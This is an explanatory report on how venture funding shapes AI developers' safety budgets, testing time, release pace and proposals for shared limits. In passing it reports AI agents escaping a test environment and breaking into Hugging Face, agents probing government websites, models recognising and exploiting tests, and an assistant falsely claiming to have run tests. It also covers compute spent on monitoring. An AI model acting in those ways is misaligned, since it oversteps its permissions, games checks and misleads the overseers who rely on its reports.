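No study appears to have compared venture-backed companies with similar companies without venture funding on injuries, product recalls, data breaches or harm to patients. Researchers could study recalls, workplace injuries and breaches of medical data by linking records published by American regulators to the funding databases that Dyck and colleagues used. Among other companies, those short of cash are known to have more workplace injuries, but this is weak evidence about the effect of venture investors, who often provide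 plenty of cash.

Research on buyout funds shows that their ownership can help or harm people other than investors. Atul Gupta and colleagues found that short-stay patients at American nursing homes were about 10% more likely to die after buyout funds bought the homes. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that workplace injuries fell after funds bought listed companies. Buyout funds usually take full control of mature businesses and use a lot of debt, so neither result transfers easily to a young AI developer with many minority investors.

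Without broad comparisons, the best evidence on harm to outsiders comes from case studies of individual companies. These studies show how harm can happen, but writers choose the companies because something went badly wrong.

### Theranos: deceiving investors and patients

Theranos said it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Its technology didn't work as promised, and patients received wrong diagnoses and late treatment. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A different jury convicted the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both groups. The court ordered Holmes to pay $452 million in restitution to investors and business partners.

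Theranos's investors would have wanted to stop the fraud, since it lost them their money and destroyed patients' trust, so better checks by investors would also have protected patients. Most of the company's money came from wealthy families and other investors outside the usual venture firms, which makes it a poor example of what specialist venture investors do. The case better illustrates what can happen when nobody with technical knowledge insists on seeing the evidence.

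A study described in the University of St.Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down* followed Theranos over 15 years using court testimony, internal emails and interviews. It attributes the spread of the fraud to the founder's dominance, weak safeguards and employees' loyalty to the company and its mission. AI developers also employ many people who believe deeply in their company's mission. That belief may lead them to speak up about problems, or to excuse a bad test result because they are sure the company will do good in the end.

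Deception of this kind can begin with a small exaggeration. *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (2026), which Tim Weiss of Imperial College London co-wrote, examines founders whom American authorities prosecuted. As the gap between a company's promises and its abilities grew, the founders hid it in more elaborate ways. An AI developer that has told investors its safeguards are reliable could do the same, first by omitting one unfavorable test result and later by designing tests to produce favorable ones. Weiss told Davis that people who set unreasonable growth expectations share the blame with founders.

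### Uber: growing first and changing the law later

The legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry coined the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" in 2017 for businesses that make changing the law a major part of their plan. Uber was one, and its early investors knew this. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and grows before regulators can respond. If regulators try to stop it, the company asks its customers to complain, and by then a ban may be too unpopular to pass.

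Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010 under the name UberCab. City and state regulators told it to stop, but it dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013 California created a new legal category for companies like Uber, with rules on insurance, vehicle inspections and drivers' criminal records. When New York's mayor tried to limit the number of its cars in 2015, Uber used its app to rally passengers and the city backed down, though it imposed a limit in 2018.

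Venture capital suits startups that launch without a permit, because growth uses up cash long before the legal position is clear. Suppose a fund would earn $1 billion if a startup succeeded, and launching without a permit raises the chance of success from 5 to 8 percent. The launch is then worth an expected $30 million to the fund. If the fund owns a fifth of the startup, fines would have to reach $150 million to cancel that gain. A fund has much less to gain from backing a fake product, because the truth will probably come out before the fund can sell its shares.

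The public may also gain. Uber gave many people cheaper and easier travel, and taxi rules had often protected taxi owners from competition. Researchers disagree about whether ride-hailing made roads safer. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found that traffic deaths rose by about 3 percent in American cities after ride-hailing services arrived. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis found that Uber reduced traffic deaths by about 4 percent, partly by giving drunk people another way home.

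Uber also tried to avoid oversight. In 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that the company had used software called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and had shown them cars that didn't exist. This deceived regulators without necessarily hurting investors. An AI developer could similarly give government testers a more cautious model than the one customers use. Investors who stood to gain from the model's release would have much less reason to expose this than to expose false revenue.

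Uber's self-driving car program is the closest parallel to safety at AI companies. In December 2016 the company began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, where the rules were looser. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, but also Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision.

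Cruise, a self-driving company that General Motors controlled, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Companies with very different owners can behave badly when they are racing to bring out the same technology, so we can't conclude from one crash that venture money was the cause.

AI developers have already used part of Uber's approach. They trained models on copyrighted books and websites before courts had decided whether this was legal, and many argue that it is. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books was less than 1 percent of its valuation at the time. Developers have less need to break safety laws, because few existed when they released their first popular models. They can still grow large enough that customers and investors would fight any rule that removed a product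 they depended on.

California could wait until Uber was operating to write rules on insurance and vehicle inspections because the early harm was limited and companies could correct many of the problems. Regulators could do the same for a chatbot that gives poor financial advice, but waiting until a model had helped someone release a dangerous virus would be too late.

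## How much AI developers spend on safety

AI developers rarely disclose how much they spend on safety. Filings for the 2026 stock-market listings included detailed figures for revenue, cash and computing contracts, but apparently no safety budget. OpenAI's draft filing might include one, but it is still confidential.

### The few published figures

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety teams. Only Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, gave a number. It reported at least ten people working on immediate product safety, such as blocking misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes.

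OpenAI told the institute about one small budget, $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The grants equal about 60 cents of every $10,000 it spent. They are obviously a tiny part of OpenAI's safety spending, but the company hasn't published the rest.

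Anthropic runs its models alongside classifiers, programs that check conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that these classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models and reduce the company's profit margins.

These figures can't be added up or compared. Z.ai counted people who protect its current products, while OpenAI's list of teams included researchers who study whether models might scheme against their users. A developer could have a large staff protecting its products and nobody studying scheming.

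### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Tech Brew, citing a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at about 1–2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. These figures come from outsiders, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike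 resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in 2023. If the team received 5 percent of that amount every year while OpenAI's computing power tripled annually, the team's share of the total would fall from 5 percent in the first year to less than 0.2 percent in the fourth without OpenAI breaking its promise.

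Chips were scarce, and the team had to compete for them with work on new models and products. A shortage of cash doesn't explain this, because Microsoft was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars. The profit cap and nonprofit board were also still in place. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence in budget discussions. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

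There is no report that investors asked OpenAI to cut the team's share. Investors may have influenced the decision indirectly, since a company that hopes to raise more money has a reason to use its best chips on work that will impress future investors. The people inside the company mattered at least as much. Kahn's sources said that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, was involved in the decisions to refuse the team's requests. Murati did not respond to Kahn either. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence and Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, the two laboratories that depend most on venture money, so having similar investors is not enough reason to expect the laboratories to treat safety research alike.

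### What OpenAI pays for now

When the team broke up, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to control future ones. OpenAI's best-documented use of resources for safety today, monitoring its most capable models, fits that emphasis. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the monitored work.

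This 20 percent is different from the one in the 2023 promise, which was a share of the company's computing power for research. The new figure is an extra cost on monitored work only. If a quarter of OpenAI's computing went to such work, monitoring would cost about 5 percent as much as all its computing. The monitoring covers training runs and tests in which advanced models use tools, and any tool use by Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

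OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), so its shareholders bear the cost, at least at first. OpenAI expanded the system after its own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shareholders also benefit from the monitoring, because another such break-in could expose OpenAI to lawsuits.

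Even precise figures on computing can be misleading. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems, and the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week. But other models used about 85 percent of the computing power this freed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). The published percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2 percent, though the restriction may have greatly slowed progress on OpenAI's best model.

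OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has made the largest financial commitment. It plans to spend $25 billion on health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. It promised to spend at least $1 billion of this within a year of March 2026, but the announcement that OpenAI cited to the Future of Life Institute gives no figure for AI resilience alone. Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it can give more to safety when the company is worth more. This gives the foundation, which can halt a dangerous model, a charitable reason to want the share price to rise.

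A developer that wants to give safety researchers more computing power has to take it from other uses. Gan (2026) compares two sources in an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking computing power from customers worsens their current service but leaves the development schedule unchanged. Taking it from research on more capable models delays those models, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare but makes customers wait for better service. Taking it from customers is the better choice when they would benefit a great deal from development finishing sooner. Otherwise, it should come from both sources.

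In one version of the model, taking computing power from customers and using most of it for safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk, so these numbers depend on assumptions about it.

A developer can take computing power for safety work from its customers or from its research, and investors would object to each for different reasons. A developer that must meet a revenue target will find it hard to take computing power from customers, while one whose valuation depends on having the best model in two years will protect its research. A young laboratory with no customers can take computing power only from research.

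### Safety scores and funding type

Since budgets are secret, researchers have scored what developers publish and do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, their plans for managing catastrophic risks, on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere, which is backed by venture and strategic investors, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

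A company that matched the best of the twelve on every measure would score 54 percent. The biggest gap was in governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Governance includes inexpensive steps, such as putting an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent on that step and most of the others scored zero. A lack of money can't explain these omissions, since Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, scored 25 percent, the same as Cohere.

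The scores apply to written commitments, which a company may fail to keep. A careful company that writes little down would also score badly.

The Future of Life Institute assesses developers' conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, including dangerous-capability tests, whistleblower protections and past safety incidents. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table adds each developer's main source of money as of 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

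| Developer | Main source of money in June 2026 | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Venture, strategic and sovereign investors | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Venture, strategic and sovereign investors | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Parent company | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Public shareholders | 0.88 | D- | D |
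| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | SpaceX, which was still private | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | Venture and strategic investors | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The developers with outside private investors include the two highest scorers and the lowest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral average 1.76, compared with 1.40 for the three developers that belong to large listed companies. Private investors also funded xAI until SpaceX bought it in February. Including xAI in the first group lowers that group's average to 1.48 and nearly eliminates the difference. DeepSeek, which had no venture investors to satisfy, also failed.

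Six or seven companies are too few to show whether financing affects safety investment, even if the pattern had no exceptions. With three developers in each group, chance alone would rank all three investor-funded ones highest one time in 20. The groups also differ in country, size and age.

The ranking matches differences in leadership more closely than differences in funding. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral came first, second, seventh and ninth, even though Nvidia has invested in all four. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers complained that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

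But the index partly measures what leaders say. Companies get credit for publishing a strategy on existential risk and for speaking openly about extreme dangers, so a chief executive who voices concern in public will raise the company's score however much the company spends on safety. The five developers that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, perhaps because careful companies are more willing to answer questions, or because their answers gave reviewers more to credit.

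Changes within one company would be better evidence than comparisons between companies. xAI's grade fell after SpaceX bought it. Elon Musk remained in control, but several co-founders left in the same period. Anthropic's listing in November is a cleaner test because its founders kept control while its shareholders changed. The next edition of the index should be the first to cover Anthropic as a listed company.

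### Cash, debt and workplace injuries

In other industries, having enough money seems to make companies safer. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after cash flow dropped, and fell when extra cash came in. Training workers and maintaining machines cost money now and prevent injuries later, so a company short of cash can put them off. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, which suggests that these savings were often bad for shareholders.

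The AI developers most likely to make similar cuts are those running out of money. Another $10 billion wouldn't necessarily make a rich developer safer. If a company can already afford every precaution it wants, extra cash makes no difference unless it starts to want more precautions. Anthropic is probably in that position. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion for the third quarter, a margin of 11 percent, and the company also has a huge cash reserve.

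Employers also have a stronger reason to prevent harm than AI developers do. An injured worker stops working and usually claims compensation, while victims of a model's misuse may be unable to prove their case.

In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity funds bought listed companies, but no similar fall when the funds bought companies that were already private. The improvement was greater at companies that seemed to have been under pressure to meet short-term targets, which suggests that this pressure had contributed to injuries.

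The 2016 study suggests that the debt used in buyouts should have increased injuries, so something else must have outweighed its effect. The most likely explanation is that managers no longer had to worry about quarterly results. Anthropic and SpaceX have done the opposite of a buyout by going public, though their founders' voting power gives them some protection from that pressure. OpenAI also plans to go public, but as far as is publicly known, Altman has no such voting power.

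### Which safety work customers pay for

Anthropic argues that safety can pay for itself. At an event held by *Wired* in December 2025, its president, Daniela Amodei, said that the market would reward safer AI, and compared publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker releasing its crash test results. If she is right, even investors who care only about profit should want a large safety budget.

Business customers say safety matters to them. In 2024 the venture firm Menlo Ventures asked 600 technology buyers at American companies why they had switched models. Security and safety came first, at 46 percent, just ahead of price at 44 percent and performance at 42 percent. However, Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its question combined keeping customer data secret with every other kind of safety.

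Anthropic had the highest safety grade of any developer in July 2026, but its growth slowed over the next three months, though its revenue still rose by 45 percent. Mowshowitz blames problems over data retention and the quality of Anthropic's models compared with those of its rivals, including several versions that users disliked. If he is right, a good safety record did little to make up for a model that seemed less useful.

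Customers have reason to pay for some kinds of safety work and almost none to pay for others.

| Safety work | Who benefits first | Why customers would or wouldn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions and invent fewer facts | The customer | Staff spend less time checking the results |
| Protecting data and stopping hostile text from hijacking a model | The customer and its own clients | A breach would cost the customer money |
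| Blocking help with biological weapons | The public | Customers gain little, and mistaken refusals annoy honest users |
| Monitoring models during training | The public and the developer | Customers never see it |
| Research on controlling future models | The public, some years later | Customers gain only if it also improves today's models |

A developer under pressure from investors can therefore spend heavily on the first two rows and call it all safety spending. The Superalignment team worked on the last row. Developers also pay for the middle rows, as with OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's classifiers, but they may do so to avoid lawsuits, new laws or a disaster rather than to win customers.

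Some safety research can also have commercial value. A method for detecting deception in a future model might also catch a coding assistant that falsely claims to have run its tests. Businesses would pay for that, so investors have good reason to fund this kind of research.

Employees may reward some safety spending more than customers do. A researcher who worries about AI may turn down a higher salary elsewhere to work for a developer with a serious safety programme, and a few such researchers can be very valuable to it. This helps only developers whose candidates care about safety and can tell whether the programme is real. OpenAI's promise to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to alignment research probably helped it recruit, and those recruits were the first to learn that it wasn't keeping the promise.

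Selling to businesses isn't enough to make a developer careful. Cohere and Mistral sell mainly to businesses, and they came last in the framework scoring and the safety index. A bank that uses one of their models to summarise documents wants accurate summaries and its data kept confidential. It loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger plan an attack, so it has no reason to pay the developer to prevent that.

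## How fast AI developers release models

Competition can push a developer to release models sooner, whoever owns the company. Customers who gain nothing from a safety test have no reason to wait for it, and a rival may release its own model first. A race between developers without investors is a useful starting point for judging whether venture funding adds to this pressure.

### A race without investors

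*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

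Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

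*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), and no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

How many precautions a team takes depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas when the maximum capability is 1.5.

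| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

Adding rivals raises the chance of disaster in every row of the table, and the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Extra teams can, however, reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

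### How money changes the race

Investors can change all three numbers in the formula. Venture funds increase *n* when they pay for new teams. They may increase *e* by offering a much larger reward to whoever finishes first, although an investor with stakes in several rivals has less reason to care which one wins. Plentiful money may also reduce *μ*. If every team can buy the same chips and hire from the same few hundred researchers, their capabilities converge, and skipping a safety test is more likely to determine which team wins.

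Unlike the teams in the race model, real developers release one model after another, and the company in second place can still sell a great deal. The race model also gives teams no reward for being known as careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that such a reward exists. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This "race to the top" should work best for practices that recruits can see, and an extra month of testing is hard to see from outside.

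### Release intervals

The table covers models that each developer presented as a new generation or as its most capable, from 2023 to 2025.

| Developer | Main source of money at the time | Releases counted | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private investors | Claude 2, 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4 and Opus 4.5 | 6 months |
| Google | Parent company | Gemini 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Private investors | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 | 7 months |
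| xAI | Private investors | Grok 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 7 months |
| Meta | Parent company | Llama 2, 3 and 4 | 10 months |

Google released models as often as Anthropic did, even though it had no funding round to prepare for. Meta appears to release models less often, but its average gap between major releases would fall to 7 months if Llama 3.1 were counted as one. The definition of a major release therefore affects the comparison at least as much as the source of funding does.

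Releases seem to have sped up in 2026. By late October, Mowshowitz was discussing customers' reactions to four Anthropic models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable) released after Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. That is at least one model every three months on average, though some were small updates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Shorter gaps between releases don't necessarily mean less testing.

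### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, according to employees who spoke to the *Washington Post*. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff.

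In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine its newest models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

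Automation can shorten a test that a developer already knows how to run, but it helps less with finding a danger that nobody has thought of. Testers also learn less from each day of testing than they used to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Competition explains these cuts better than a shortage of cash does. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Less than two weeks before the *Financial Times* described the hurried tests of o3, SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, more than investors had ever promised it before. The hypothetical developer with 18 months of cash, by contrast, hurried because its money was running out.

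### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI promised to be open about how they manage severe risks. Their record of keeping that promise was mixed the following year.

| Model | Released | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
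| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 23 days later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A short card 22 days later |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Same day, with little on extreme risks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 42 days later |

Google said that its early release was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but both models were available to the public. Google and OpenAI were about equally late with their reports despite their different funding, while Anthropic published on time, though it had much the same kinds of investor as OpenAI. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it stops outsiders from objecting before a release. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the day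 they release a new frontier model.

### Promises to pause

In March 2023 an open letter called for developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading developers paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced xAI less than four months later, adding another competitor. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense at the time because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

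Several developers did promise to stop if their own safeguards fell behind. Later versions of these promises depend more on what rivals do.

| Developer | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind, with a loophole for extreme emergencies | February 2026: no promise to pause alone; may delay if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |
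| OpenAI | December 2023: release no model that remains high-risk after safeguards | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: define dangerous levels of ability and prepare safeguards for each | February 2025: its use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

OpenAI can use its clause only if it confirms that the risk has changed, says publicly that it is relaxing its requirements, judges that doing so won't meaningfully add to the danger, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. The company tightened its policy in September 2025 by extending safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models.

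A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a developer's caution may prevent little harm if a rival has already released a model that can help someone build a weapon. But developers can use the same argument whenever a competitor is careless, and if they all do, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone.

Anthropic's change is the clearest because it gave up a promise to act even if its competitors didn't. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the same month, so it wasn't short of money, though investors who had just paid a high price may have welcomed the change.

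### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since held models back while relying on private investors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public, because the model was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. Amodei wrote that it could have led to disruption of the financial sector and critical infrastructure. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems first. In June, it offered access to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, as *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) recounts. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the delay could give defenders only limited time.

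A limited release does a developer less commercial harm than a full delay, because the developer can still serve selected customers and show investors what the model can do.

OpenAI halted training in July after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had moved resources to safety. OpenAI halted training again in September after agents behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

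Days later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also had a political reason to look careful, because it announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Still, the delay shows that a developer preparing to list its shares can hold back a finished model.

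OpenAI later said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company still raised money in November at a much higher valuation than in August.

### Proposals for shared limits

From mid-2026, AI developers and their staff asked for rules that would slow the whole industry. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development collectively (Quartz, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help (Nolan, 2026). Staff at companies with very different owners evidently felt the same pressure.

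Amodei's September plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which is consistent with what it later told investors in its listing documents.

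In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure for such limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower score usually means a more capable model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea a week later. Under their plan, developers would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

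Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected that the pretraining score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. A limit on pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

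Developers might also cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity by making a model look weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly. They support a perplexity limit but think other proposals would work better.

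The race model suggests another danger, that publishing scores could make a close race closer if no agreement follows. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Yet nobody can enforce an agreement without sharing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows one compromise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw confidential evidence and published its main conclusions, while Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

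Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The design of a limit would affect who benefits. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leader's advantage, while a fixed ceiling would let rivals catch up.

### Can one developer slow down alone?

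Developers have shown that they can pause for weeks. Amodei thinks an extra "year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but that would be a much longer delay.

Anthropic could probably afford to pause new model releases for at least a year, since it has enough cash to meet its computing commitments for that long and its existing models would still bring in money. But if rivals kept improving their models, customers could leave, and shareholders who had paid for rapid growth would see their shares lose value. OpenAI would find a long pause harder because it spent far more than it earned in 2025 and still depends on new investors. Google has advertising revenue to fall back on, though Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that the company planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

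A shared limit on release speed would remove developers' fear of losing customers to a faster rival, but they would still have to pay for the computing they have committed to buy. Anthropic, for example, needs much more revenue than it has now to meet its commitments. If every developer slowed at once, all of them might struggle to earn enough to pay for their contracts, and they would then share a reason to ask for a looser limit.

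Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. That help looks uncertain, since Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Does venture money add to the hurry?

The record doesn't show that venture financing makes a developer release models faster than its competitors. Google released models about as fast as Anthropic and published a safety report about as late as OpenAI did. OpenAI cut its testing time when plenty of funding was available to it, and later delayed a model while it was still raising more. Safe Superintelligence, the developer whose financing is closest to pure venture capital, raised billions of dollars before releasing anything.

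Outside investment probably sped up the industry by funding more competitors. Google had its own chatbot technology before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but its executives worried that a faulty product could damage its reputation. Google announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI could not have forced that decision without investors. The largest was Microsoft, which was a strategic investor rather than a venture fund. Comparing Google with OpenAI today does not show this effect, because both now face the competition that outside investment helped create.

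A better comparison would examine how several developers responded to the same release by a rival. Researchers would record how many days each developer spent testing its next model, from the end of training to release, and how many months of cash it had left. If venture financing adds pressure beyond that of competition, developers that will soon need another round should cut testing more than Google or Meta, and the gap should narrow after they raise money. Researchers would also have to account for differences in how risky the models were.

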